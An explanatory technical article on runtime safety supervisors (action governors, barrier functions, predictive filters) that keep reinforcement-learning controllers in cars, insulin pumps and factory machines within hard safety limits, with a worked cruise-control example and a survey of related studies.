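# Enforcing safety limits on learning controllers in self-driving cars, medical devices and manufacturing

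## Limits that must hold at every moment, and how a supervisor enforces them

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and acts on a physical process. A car with adaptive cruise control measures the gap to the car ahead and adjusts its throttle and brakes. An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor under the wearer's skin and adjusts the dose every few minutes. A factory robot arm slows as a worker approaches. Engineers used to write these controllers by hand, from equations describing the vehicle, the body or the arm. They increasingly use learning-enabled controllers, whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from data. Many are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward.

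Each of these machines must respect a limit the whole time it runs, such as a minimum gap, a glucose level below which the wearer is in danger, or a minimum distance from a worker. A well-trained controller will usually respect it. But nobody can check a large neural network in every situation it might encounter, so engineers often add a supervisor, a separate layer that checks each proposed action and changes or replaces it if it is unsafe. People in different fields keep reinventing this idea, which is partly why it has so many names, including safety filter, shield, governor and safety layer. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, calls its onboard version a "validation layer". *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists several more names, including "sandboxing" and "emergency braking".

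### At every step, or on average

Write x_t for the state of the machine and its surroundings at time step t (speeds, distances, glucose level) and u_t for the action the controller takes at that step. Let C be the set of permitted combinations of state and action. A pointwise constraint is the requirement

(x_t, u_t) ∈ C for every t = 0, 1, 2, …

For the cruise controller, C might contain every combination in which the gap is at least five metres and the brakes can deliver the commanded braking. Papers on reinforcement learning, including *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), often call this a "hard" or "state-wise" constraint.

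Much of reinforcement learning uses something weaker. The designer gives each violation a cost c and sets a budget d, and the controller must satisfy

E[ c(x_0, u_0) + c(x_1, u_1) + … ] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over many runs. This is an average-cost constraint, and it permits individual violations.

A controller can meet an average-cost constraint and still break its safety limit several times an hour. Suppose a driving controller makes 10 decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and breaks its following-distance limit on 1 decision in 10,000. It complies 99.99% of the time but breaks the limit an average of 3.6 times an hour. If each violation has a cost of 1 and the budget for an hour's drive is 3.6, the controller meets its constraint. It would also meet the constraint if 99 drives had no violations and the hundredth had 360, meaning the car followed too closely for a total of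 36 seconds.

More or better training does not close this gap. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) points out that the budget covers all starting states and runs together, so even an optimal solution to the average-cost problem can break the pointwise limit on a particular run. A high-probability guarantee does not close the gap either. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its constraint holds with high probability for every controller tried during learning, but that constraint bounds only expected cost, and the paper states explicitly that single runs can exceed the bound. One remedy is to turn the budget into a rule for each action. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the remaining budget and time to compute a ceiling on the cost of the next action, which is already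 a kind of supervision.

Good performance later cannot make up for a collision or a seizure from low glucose, so the limits that prevent them must hold at every moment, not just on average. Average-cost constraints suit quantities that add up, such as wear or energy. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) also notes that strict limits can be impossible to meet, or too cautious to be useful, when the machine faces a lot of uncertainty.

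### Why checking the next step is not enough

A supervisor can't enforce a limit just by predicting the state one step ahead and rejecting any action that would break the limit, because physical things have momentum.

A car driving at a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. If its controller makes 10 decisions a second, the car covers 2 metres per step, so a check that looks only one step ahead allows it to hold that speed until fewer than 2 metres remain. By then the car has been too close to stop for more than a second, and even with full braking it hits the wall at about 19 metres per second.

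The supervisor needs to use the safe set, which is the set of states from which some allowed sequence of actions can keep the limits satisfied from then on. For the car and the wall, with distance s, speed v and maximum braking a, it is the set of states in which v² ≤ 2as. A car outside this set may not have reached the wall yet, but it is moving too fast to stop in time. From every state in the safe set, at least one allowed action leads to another state in the set, a property control engineers call "control invariance". The supervisor can therefore keep the limits satisfied indefinitely by looking only one step ahead, provided it checks that the next state is in the safe set and not just that it satisfies the limits.

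When something other than the controller affects the outcome, such as a car ahead that may brake, the property must hold for every disturbance up to an assumed worst case, called the disturbance bound. A more pessimistic bound gives a smaller safe set.

It is often hard to find a safe set that is also useful. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, observe that a robot can always stay safe by never moving, though customers may not accept such a robot. They recall early self-driving prototypes that gave up on merging into a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. The standard way to compute the largest safe set, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, works backwards from the forbidden states over a grid. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. Even four can be slow. *Learning Reachability-Based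 Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 16.3 hours of computation for a simple four-variable model. Most practical supervisors therefore use a smaller safe set that can be found.

### The three parts of a supervisor

Hsu and colleagues show that supervisors that look very different share the same three parts. A monitor checks whether the controller's proposed action is safe. A fallback, either a single action or a whole strategy, is available if it is not. An intervention rule determines when the supervisor steps in and how much of the controller's choice it keeps.

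Hobbs and colleagues describe a system on F-16 fighters that has all three parts. The controller it supervises is a human pilot. Its monitor continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began recovering now, and compares that path with a map of the terrain. Its fallback is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. Its rule is to intervene when the predicted path, plus a buffer, touches the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

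In deciding when the system should intervene, developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" because pilots can switch the system off. One of them told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so. The developers had pilots fly at the ground and recover when they felt they had to, and used the results to set the intervention at 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. An intervention after that point does not count as a nuisance.

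A supervisor can keep a machine within its limits indefinitely by approving an action only if the fallback would still work afterwards. If it rejects the next action, it can use the fallback it checked one step earlier. The guarantee therefore carries over from each step to the next, provided the machine starts in a state from which the fallback works.

### The main designs

Simplex, the oldest of the common designs, pairs the high-performance controller with a simple trusted one and switches to the trusted one when the state nears the edge of the safe set. It is easy to understand and comparatively easy to certify, but the abrupt switch is a weakness. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, tested a basic version in simulation on a pendulum balanced upright, with a high-performance controller designed to push against the limits. The limits held, but the motor torque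 chattered at the boundary, and the safe set covered only a small part of the permitted region. In a medical device, a sudden change may itself do harm. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, cite work on pacemakers in which a switch from 65 to 120 beats a minute could leave the patient dizzy. To smooth the transition, they blend the two controllers' outputs with weights that a learning algorithm adjusts. A small model car left its track 60% less often with blending than under the learned controller alone. But a blend of a safe action and an unsafe one may be unsafe, so the method does not guarantee that limits hold at every moment, and Ramakrishna and colleagues restrict it to systems that can tolerate some violations.

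A second family changes the action as little as possible. At each step the supervisor solves a small optimisation problem: among the actions that keep the machine safe, find the one nearest to what the controller proposed. An action governor does this with a safe set computed in advance. (The older reference governor adjusts the target given to the controller and leaves the controller's output alone.) A control barrier function does it with a formula h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge; for the car and the wall, h = 2as − v² will serve while the car is moving forward. The supervisor permits only actions for which

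h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x_t), with γ between 0 and 1.

If γ is 0.1, the margin can shrink by at most a tenth per step, so it never falls below zero, and the correction increases gradually as the car approaches the edge. For many machines, the optimisation is simple enough to solve hundreds of times a second. Finding h is the hard part. Even the distance to the wall does not work, because the brakes act directly on speed and only indirectly on distance. There is no general method for finding h for complicated machines.

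Predictive filters plan an escape before each action instead of computing a large safe set. Given the controller's proposal, the filter searches for a sequence of actions, such as twenty, that begins as close to the proposal as possible, keeps every predicted state within the limits, and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as at a standstill clear of traffic. It applies the first action and then plans again. If it finds no plan at the next step, it continues with the rest of the last one. Model predictive shielding, a version that needs less computation, simulates one fixed fallback, such as full braking, and allows the proposal if the fallback would still succeed afterwards. In both cases the set of safe end states can be small and simple because the filter checks at each step that the machine can reach it. Schoellig and colleagues describe this as moving computation from beforehand to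 while the machine is running. It requires a processor fast enough to plan in time and a model accurate enough to trust over the whole horizon, since small errors grow as the prediction lengthens.

Some designs guarantee safety only with some probability. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) uses one car following another as its running example, and models the changes in the leader's speed as Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so there is no worst case to plan for. The fallback chooses whichever action makes a safe outcome most likely, and the theorem gives a probability that the safety rule holds. The period this probability covers matters a great deal. A 1-in-10,000 chance of violation *per step*, if the steps are independent, leaves about a 3% chance of driving for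 an hour without a violation. Hsu and colleagues think probabilistic guarantees are reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but doubtful for a self-driving car, where the worst events are rare and a statistical assessment can easily miss them. Worst-case designs have a related problem, because someone has to choose the worst case, and the same rare events may lie outside it.

### The argument for a supervisor, and what it assumes

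Commercial aviation regulators reserve the phrase "extremely improbable" for failures expected less than once in a billion flight hours. No test programme can log enough hours to show that a neural network meets a standard like that, and methods for proving properties of large networks directly cannot yet show it either. The argument for a supervisor is that if it keeps the machine in the safe set *whatever* the controller proposes, engineers need to verify only the supervisor. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification then gets no harder as the learned controller grows more complicated, and that engineers need not repeat it when they retrain the controller. Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, can ruin the controller's performance without invalidating the safety argument, as long as the supervisor's own assumptions still hold.

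The same independence lets a controller learn by trial and error on real equipment. Schoellig and colleagues give a textbook demonstration in which a learner swings up and balances a pole on a cart while a supervisor keeps the cart between two positions. The cart stayed within these limits throughout training, and the learner reached good performance in fewer attempts than an unsupervised one, presumably because it wasted less time in positions it should have avoided.

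A supervisor adds parts that can fail, and it must itself be checked, a problem Hobbs and colleagues put as "who checks the checker?" They advise against a supervisor wherever a simple controller would do the job, and they do not regard one as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller. A supervisor that often overrides the controller will push the machine into states the controller never saw in training, and *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) warns that the controller may then be unable to finish its task. The same paper builds its supervisor from learned components so that it can work from camera images, and acknowledges that this rules out a formal guarantee. A learned supervisor may well help, but the argument above no longer covers it, because the supervisor has to be verified and now contains parts that nobody can verify.

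Even a fully verified supervisor guarantees safety only under certain conditions. Hsu and colleagues complain that critics mistake engineers' claims of safety under stated operating conditions for claims of "absolute safety". Those conditions amount to four premises, and different ones are hard to meet in driving, medicine and manufacturing.

1. The state is known. Wabersich and colleagues assume continuous, direct measurement of the state, as most of the theory does. Real machines have sensors with noise and delay. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a camera may show an object's shape while its mass and friction stay uncertain, and that the scene goes on changing while the computer works. A supervisor that is wrong about the gap will approve the wrong actions with perfect logic.

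2. The model and the disturbance bound hold. The safe set comes from equations, and if the brakes are weaker than the equations assume, or the car ahead stops harder, the proof is about some other car. In hardware tests for *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, the barrier function briefly went negative, meaning that the robot had left its computed safe set. An extra physical margin around the obstacles prevented a collision while the supervisor recovered. Engineers add such margins because they expect the model to be somewhat wrong, but how much margin is enough is a judgement that the proof does not supply.

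3. The limit is the right one. Verification can show that the machine stays within C. It cannot show that staying within C keeps people from harm. The F-16 system must not pull up during aerial refuelling, for instance, and nothing in a limit on distance from the ground implies that. The developers had to think of it.

4. A safe fallback exists. A car can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback may have to be a holding circle. Some situations offer nothing safe at all. Outside the safe set, by definition, no sequence of actions is sure to keep the limits, and the most a supervisor can do is aim for the smallest violation, which is what Li and colleagues train their controller to do there. A machine can get there because one of the other premises failed, or because someone switched it on in the wrong place.

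## A cruise controller that learns under a supervisor

Adaptive cruise control is a good first case because the supervisor's arithmetic can be checked with a pocket calculator. The controller chooses only the car's own acceleration, and only one other vehicle matters. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) used a reinforcement learner as the controller and placed a supervisor between it and the car. The supervisor is an action governor, which means it changes each proposed action as little as it can. It is "robust" because it allows for anything the car ahead might do within an assumed bound. Ford funded the work, and two of its engineers co-wrote the paper. The method is intended for a controller that keeps learning on board a working car, where mistakes made while learning have real consequences.

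### The model and the headway rule

Three numbers describe the situation: the gap s to the car ahead, in metres; the relative speed r, which is the lead car's speed minus the car's own and so is negative when the gap is closing; and the car's own speed v. The controller acts every half second. If u is the car's acceleration during that half second and w is the lead car's, then

s_{t+1} = s_t + 0.5 r_t + 0.125 (w_t − u_t)

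r_{t+1} = r_t + 0.5 (w_t − u_t)

v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.5 u_t

These are the equations for motion under constant acceleration. The car can apply any u from −3 to 3 m/s². Li and colleagues set this range for comfort, and brakes can slow a car much harder. The lead car's acceleration w is the disturbance. The supervisor is not given w in advance and assumes only that it lies between −1.5 and 1.5 m/s².

The limit applies to headway, the time the car would need to cover the gap at its current speed. It must stay between one and two seconds:

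1 ≤ s / max(v, 5) ≤ 2

Below 5 m/s the rule uses 5 m/s instead of the real speed, so even a stationary car must stay 5 to 10 metres behind the one ahead. The upper limit is more for following efficiently than for avoiding a crash, but the supervisor enforces both limits the same way.

The upper limit also makes the permitted region non-convex, meaning that a state halfway between two permitted states can break the rule. For example, a stationary car may have a gap of 10 metres, and a car at 10 m/s may have a gap of 20 metres. Halfway between them is a car at 5 m/s with a gap of 15 metres, which breaks the rule because its headway is three seconds. Many fast methods for computing safe sets cannot handle non-convex regions.

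### Working backwards from the forbidden states

Li and colleagues find the safe set by finding everything outside it. Let X_0 be the set of states that break the headway rule now. The next set, X_1, adds the states in which the car is about to break it: whatever acceleration the car chooses, the lead car has some response that puts the next state in X_0. Then X_2 adds the states from which the lead car can force the next state into X_1, and so on. In general,

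X_k = X_0 ∪ { x : for every allowed u there is an allowed w that puts the next state in X_{k−1} }

The order of "for every u" and "there is a w" matters because the car chooses u before the lead car responds with w, so the calculation assumes the worst response at every step. A state belongs to X_k exactly when the lead car can force a violation within k steps. Li and colleagues call the sets X_k unrecoverable.

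Each set contains the one before it, and the safe set is everything outside all of them. From every state in the safe set, at least one action keeps the next state in the set for every w, since otherwise the recursion would have removed that state. The safe set is also as large as possible, because from any state outside it, a lead car that stays within its bound can eventually force a safety violation whatever the controller does. A supervisor could permit more states only by assuming that the lead car can do less.

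The computer represents each set as a collection of flat-sided shapes. In each round it enlarges the previous set by every shift the lead car could cause, keeps only the points that no choice of u can move out of the enlarged set, and runs the equations of motion backwards to find the states that lead to those points. Li and colleagues ran ten rounds, which cover five seconds of driving, but computing the safe set in principle requires infinitely many. Stopping early can leave unsafe states in the safe set, because only later rounds would rule them out. The guarantee therefore holds for all time only if the sets have stopped growing by the last round.

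All of that happens before the car moves. On the road, the supervisor takes the learner's proposal û and solves

minimise (u − û)² over −3 ≤ u ≤ 3, such that the next state is in the safe set for every w from −1.5 to 1.5

The next state must stay outside every forbidden shape. A state is outside a flat-sided shape if it is beyond at least one of the shape's faces, so the solver has to choose a face for each shape. These either-or choices make the problem a mixed-integer one, which usually takes longer to solve than a smooth one.

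### One step by hand

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the lead car at 15 m/s, with 24 metres between them. The headway is 1.2 seconds, so the rule holds, but the gap is closing at 5 m/s. The learner, perhaps as part of its exploration, proposes to accelerate at 0.5 m/s².

If the lead car brakes at its limit of 1.5 m/s², then half a second later the gap is 24 − 2.5 − 0.125 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 21.25 metres, the car's speed is 20.25 m/s, and the headway is 1.05 seconds. A supervisor that checked only the next state against the rule would approve the action.

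But the gap is now closing at 6 m/s. If the car brakes at its full 3 m/s² while the lead car keeps braking, after another half second the gap is 21.25 − 3 + 0.125 × (3 − 1.5) = 18.44 metres and the speed is 18.75 m/s. The headway is 0.98 seconds, which breaks the rule even at maximum allowed braking. The proposal leads to a state in X_1, so the governor must reject it.

To find the nearest acceptable action, let u be the first acceleration and assume full braking afterwards, against a lead car that brakes at its limit throughout. Two seconds from the start, the gap is 14.375 − 0.875u metres and the speed is 15.5 + 0.5u m/s. A headway of at least one second means that the first number is no smaller than the second, which gives

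u ≤ −1.125 / 1.375 ≈ −0.82 m/s²

The same calculation gives looser limits at other times: 0.14 m/s² at one second, −0.61 at one and a half, and −0.73 at two and a half. The governor therefore replaces the slight acceleration with braking of about 0.82 m/s². The table compares the two choices when the lead car brakes at its limit and the following car brakes fully after the first half second.

| Time from start | Gap, speed and headway after +0.5 m/s² | Gap, speed and headway after −0.82 m/s² |
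|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 21.25 m, 20.25 m/s, 1.05 s | 21.41 m, 19.59 m/s, 1.09 s |
| 1.0 s | 18.44 m, 18.75 m/s, 0.98 s | 18.93 m, 18.09 m/s, 1.05 s |
| 1.5 s | 16.00 m, 17.25 m/s, 0.93 s | 16.82 m, 16.59 m/s, 1.01 s |
| 2.0 s | 13.94 m, 15.75 m/s, 0.88 s | 15.09 m, 15.09 m/s, 1.00 s |
| 2.5 s | 12.25 m, 14.25 m/s, 0.86 s | 13.73 m, 13.59 m/s, 1.01 s |

The learner's choice would have broken the rule for several steps in a row. Once the car had accelerated for that first half second, no action it was allowed to take could have prevented this. The cars would not have crashed, because the gap would have stopped shrinking at 9.25 metres, when both were moving at 8.25 m/s.

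The correction is so mild that, if the lead car does brake at its limit, the governed car arrives exactly at the edge of the safe set and has to brake at its full 3 m/s² for the next second and a half. The governor makes each correction as small as possible separately and does not plan for the smoothest ride over several steps.

### What the simulations tested

The learner in the study was a neural network that estimated how much reward each acceleration would eventually bring. It usually chose the acceleration with the highest estimate and sometimes tried one at random. The reward was highest at a headway of 1.5 seconds. Before training, the controller aimed for 2.5 seconds, which was outside the permitted range, so it would start badly without supervision. The lead car followed 30-second segments of the FTP75 driving cycle, a standard record of speeds in city traffic.

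Li and colleagues ran the training 20 times with the governor and 20 times without. Without it, the learner broke the headway rule often at first and occasionally even after training. With it, the learner never broke the rule, in training or in the validation runs afterwards. Solving for the action took about 30 milliseconds on average on a desktop PC, of the 500 available in each step. That leaves a comfortable margin, but the longest solve time matters more than the average because the governor has to finish in time at every step.

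The runs produced no violations, as the proof predicts, so they mainly check that Li and colleagues computed the sets and wrote the software correctly. They could hardly have exposed a bad assumption, because Li and colleagues took both the bound of 1.5 m/s² and the lead car's behaviour from the FTP75 cycle. The simulated lead car therefore never braked harder than the bound allowed.

Real drivers do brake harder. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the lead car makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s². It stops in 25 metres. The following car, limited to 3 m/s², needs almost 67 metres even if it reacts instantly. At the target headway of 1.5 seconds it has the 30-metre gap plus those 25 metres, and it hits the lead car at about 8 m/s. At two seconds, the longest headway the rule allows, it still hits the lead car, at about 3 m/s. A production car would presumably have a separate emergency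 brake for this, but then the safety argument for emergencies rests on the emergency brake and not on the governor. (The following-distance rule in the next section also begins from assumed braking limits, and much depends on how its authors choose them.)

The simulation also gave the supervisor exact values for the gap and both speeds, and the car responded to each command instantly, neither of which is true on a road. Another simulation discussed below, of a car learning to steer, includes a 0.3-second lag between the commanded acceleration and the car's actual acceleration. That lag is more than half of the cruise controller's time step.

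### When the machine itself is uncertain

Widening the bound on w can cover some modelling errors, but it works poorly for a quantity such as mass, which changes how strongly the machine responds to every command. *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) extends the governor to such cases. Its example is a tray that carries tools between stations on an assembly line, modelled as a mass on a spring and pulled by a magnet that cannot push. The load may be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 kilograms, and an unknown force of up to 1 newton acts on the tray. The tray must slow down as it approaches a station so that it makes contact at no more than 0.5 m/s.

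The governor does not need the exact load. It chooses a force that would keep both the lightest and the heaviest tray in the same flat-sided piece of the safe set. Because the equations are linear in the reciprocal of the mass, that force keeps every load in between there too. Li and colleagues tested the governor against a disturbance that always pushed the tray the way it was already moving, which is a harder test than a recorded drive cycle. They also ran 500 simulations with random loads and forces and found no violations in any of them. These tests also stayed within the assumed bounds, but they did reach those bounds.

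In the same study, Li and colleagues tried to remove the solver, because optimisation software is difficult to certify for a safety-critical product. They trained a neural network to imitate the supervised controller's actions, which cut computing time by more than 95% on average. However, the safety limits are no longer guaranteed, since even a near-perfect imitation can break one. They suggest using the network in machines that can tolerate a slight violation.

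### A returnable set and a backup controller

The recursion gives the largest safe set, but the number of flat-sided shapes can grow quickly with each round, and adding variables makes this worse. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor*, settle for a set that is easier to find. They start from a backup controller, a simple design that steers the machine towards a constant target, which in a cruise controller might be a fixed headway. The backup does not have to perform well or respect the limits from every state.

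They then look for a set of pairs, each a state and a target, with two properties. First, if the backup takes over in any pair's state and holds that pair's target, the machine stays within its limits under any disturbance within the bound. Second, the set is "returnable", meaning the backup eventually brings the machine back into it. The machine may leave the set for a few steps, as long as it stays within the limits. Most safe sets in the literature meet a stricter requirement, that the machine never leaves. Dropping that requirement lets the engineer use a simpler set that takes less memory to store and less time to check.

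At each step, the generalized governor searches for the action closest to the learner's that respects the limits at that step and puts the next state in the set for every disturbance. If it finds such an action, it applies it. Otherwise, it runs the backup with the target that brings the backup's action closest to the learner's. While the machine is outside the set, the governor keeps the last target it chose.

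At any moment, the last acceptable action the governor found had put the machine in the set. Since then only the backup has run, and the governor has changed its target only at states in the set, from which the backup is safe indefinitely. The limits therefore hold. This half of the argument does not use returnability, which ensures that the governor keeps getting opportunities to change its target.

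For machines with only a few variables, Fang and colleagues build the set on a grid. They start with steady states that are plainly safe, such as a machine at rest at its target. They then repeatedly add any pair that satisfies the limits and can lead only to states already in the set. In a two-variable example, the final set was considerably larger than the starting set and closely matched the result of a separate method for linear systems. The linear method can handle many more variables but requires convex limits, so it would not work with the headway rule in its current form.

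In the same example, they compared the governor with a control barrier function, the formula-based supervisor described in the previous section. A disturbance unknown to the controller pushed the unsupervised system past its limits, but both supervisors kept it within them. When the machine has limits on its actions as well as its states, a barrier function may reach a point where no permitted action satisfies its condition. The governor provably avoids this if it starts from a state where an acceptable action exists and the disturbance stays within its bound.

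### When the limit cannot be kept

If the lead car brakes harder than the bound allows, the following car may end up outside the safe set. The optimisation problem then has no solution, so the supervisor has no action to suggest. *A Unified Safety Protection and Extension Governor* (Li, Li and Kolmanovsky, 2023) presents a supervisor that delays the violation for as long as possible. The extra time gives a driver or another system a better chance to respond, and the lead car may stop braking in the meantime.

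They compute a series of nested sets. The k-step set contains states from which the car can be guaranteed to stay within the limits for at least k more steps, and the innermost set contains states from which it can be guaranteed to do so indefinitely. If some action reaches the innermost set, the supervisor picks the one nearest to the controller's proposal, as before. If none does, it picks an action that reaches the k-step set for the largest possible k.

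Trying each set in turn would find that k, but slowly, partly because solvers can take a long time to establish that a problem has no solution. Li and colleagues instead solve a single problem in which the next state may miss any of the sets, with a penalty for each miss. In their example, the weight on a miss is 1,024 for the limit at the very next step, 512 for the one-step set, and so on down to 2 for the innermost set, so the solver gives up the most distant guarantees first. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, this gives the right answer if the weights grow steeply enough. Their method took 46.5 milliseconds per step on a laptop, against 2.18 seconds for trying the sets one by one. The controller acts every 250 milliseconds, so only the faster method could run in a car.

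The example is a simpler car-following problem. The gap must stay between 10 and 20 metres, and the car can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s². The supervisor is designed for a lead car that accelerates or brakes at no more than 1 m/s². The supervised controller is deliberately useless and always proposes zero acceleration. Li and colleagues tried three cases.

In the first, the cars start 15 metres apart at equal speeds and the lead car brakes at its assumed limit throughout. The following car reaches the edge of the innermost set and stays there.

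In the second case, the gap is 15 metres but is closing at 4 m/s, and no action can keep it above the 10-metre limit. The supervisor brakes fully at every step, and the gap falls below the limit at the seventh step, after 1.75 seconds. The controller chose to do nothing, which would have broken the limit at the fifth step, so the supervisor delays the violation by half a second. From the first step, the supervisor also correctly computes how long it can keep the gap above the limit, which would be useful for warning a driver.

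The third case is the most relevant to the emergency stop above. The car starts in the innermost set, but for a few steps the lead car's acceleration exceeds the assumed bound and pushes the car out. The supervisor delays a safety violation until the lead car's acceleration is back within the bound, then steers the car back into the set. An ordinary governor would have had no solution once the car left the set.

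Delaying a violation makes sense when a car is closing on another, because the hardest braking both delays the impact and gives the lowest speed at impact. In other cases, a later violation can be a worse one. A supervisor that counts only the time before the first violation will choose a severe violation in two seconds over a trivial one in one second. Where severity matters more than timing, an engineer would want a different objective.

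### What the learner learns under supervision

A supervisor that overrides a learner also changes the data it learns from, and researchers disagree about whether this does harm. In the worked step, the learner proposed +0.5 m/s², but the car braked at 0.82 m/s², and the reward came from the braking. In the cruise-control study, Li and colleagues had the learner record that reward against its own proposal and gave it no signal that the supervisor had intervened, so that it would keep exploring every action. As a result, the learner may come to rate a dangerous acceleration highly because sensible braking followed each time it proposed one, so such a controller should never run without its supervisor.

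In that study, the controller trained faster with the governor than without it, and its rewards varied less. However, the set-up favoured that result, because the governor kept the car's headway between one and two seconds, close to the best-rewarded value, before the controller had learned anything.

In an older experiment, by contrast, supervision slightly hindered learning. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) simulated a car learning to follow a winding path on a narrow road without straying more than a metre from the centre. The supervisor was a predictive filter whose escape plans covered three seconds and had to end with the car on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The unsupervised learner left the road in many of its attempts, while the supervised one stayed on it in every attempt, and the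 filter intervened far less often by the thirtieth. But over 100 experiments, the supervised learner had on average "slightly slower convergence and slightly worse performance" than the unsupervised one.

Two features of that experiment help explain the loss. The unsupervised car used for comparison did not have to obey the limit and was free to leave the road. Where a limit gets in the way of the task, obeying it causes some loss under any method of supervision. The filter was also very cautious. Wabersich and colleagues had built its model from 30 seconds of driving data, and they shrank the limits to allow for error. Although the car could accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the filter's plans could use no more than 0.44 m/s².

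*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the long run, a controller learning under a "perfect" filter can perform as well as the best controller that obeys the limits. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action would take the machine out of the largest possible safe set.

The filter turns whatever a controller proposes into safe behaviour, so no controller working through it can earn more reward than the best safe controller. The best safe controller proposes only safe actions, which the filter leaves unchanged, so it earns the same reward with or without the filter. The highest reward achievable with the filter therefore equals the highest a safe controller can achieve without it. To the learner, the filter is part of the environment, so any learning method guaranteed to find the best behaviour in ordinary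 problems of this type will also find it here.

The proof requires that training always start in the safe set, that rewards be bounded, and that the machine, its surroundings and the filter not change over time. The same filter must also stay in place after training. The hardest condition to meet is that the filter be perfect. If it is too cautious, it will sometimes alter the best safe controller's actions, and the second step of the argument fails. The 2019 filter was too cautious in this way, so its result doesn't contradict the theorem.

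The cruise governor comes closer. Its safe set is the largest one for the assumed bounds, apart from the rounding-off at ten rounds, and it leaves safe actions alone. But if the lead cars it meets never brake at 1.5 m/s² when the car is close behind them, the governor is more cautious than it needs to be, and a less cautious supervisor could let the learner perform better. Raising the bound to cover emergency stops would make the governor even more cautious. Even with the theorem, choosing the disturbance bound means trading safety against performance. The requirement that nothing change over time is also awkward for a controller meant to keep learning as its car ages.

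Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of problems for safe reinforcement learning. One task was to reach a goal without hitting pillars or a wall, and the other was to circle quickly inside a square wall. The robot has more than 40 sensor readings, far too many to compute an exact safe set, so they trained neural networks to approximate one and to supply a fallback. One version of the filter relied only on a network's estimate of whether the robot was safe. A stricter version, as in model predictive shielding, used simulation to check that the robot could still come to a safe stop after each action.

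Over five training runs on each task, the stricter filter allowed no violations. The version that relied on the network allowed some, but fewer than two standard methods that penalise violations instead of blocking them. Controllers trained under either filter earned at least as much reward as the others. Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense, so the experiment supports the looser claim that a good approximation need not hurt performance. The stricter filter also had an advantage because it relied on simulation and the tasks were themselves simulated.

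The theorem covers only the final result of learning, and Oh and colleagues leave its speed for later work. In their experiments, the filter's effect on learning speed depended on the task. The robot learned the circling task much faster under the stricter filter and ended up better at it, probably because the reward for speed kept leading the unfiltered robot into the wall, which wasted its attempts. The filter made little difference in the goal-reaching task, where the shortest path was often clear anyway. The cruise controller fits the same pattern. Supervision seems to speed up learning when it keeps the learner away from experience that would have taught it nothing useful, and to slow learning down when it blocks actions that a good controller would need.

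Designers must also decide whether the learner should receive a signal when the supervisor intervenes. Without one, it may keep pushing against the limit, and earlier studies cited by Oh and colleagues found controllers that oscillated as a result. Whenever their governor changes an action, Fang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the size of the change. With a perfect filter, the penalty should not reduce the learner's eventual performance, because the best safe controller never triggers it. The penalty encourages the learner to propose safe actions itself, so the supervisor needs to intervene less.

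### Supervising the plan instead of the pedals

In all of these designs except the assembly-line imitation network, the supervisor determines the final action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) places the supervisor at an earlier stage of control. The paper's simulated car drifts, cornering with its rear tyres sliding at the limit of their grip. Racing drivers do this deliberately, and an automated car might need to on ice or while avoiding an obstacle. Drifting is unstable, and small errors in the assumed grip of the road make the calculation unreliable.

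At each step, the learner outputs how sharply the path should curve and how much friction the road offers. A conventional controller uses these two numbers to calculate a steady drift, meaning a combination of speed, sliding angle and rate of turn that the car can sustain, and then sets the steering and the rear-wheel force to hold it. A predictive filter between the learner and the controller searches for a sequence of curvatures that starts close to the learner's, changes smoothly, and keeps the car's predicted position within the track. The learner loses reward when the car strays from the path, loses more when it strays by over a lane's width, and receives a large penalty if the conventional controller cannot find a solution.

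In simulation, the complete system followed the path more accurately than a planner based on model predictive control, and needed less computation. The comparison tested the whole design, including the learned friction estimate, so it does not show how the filter affects learning.

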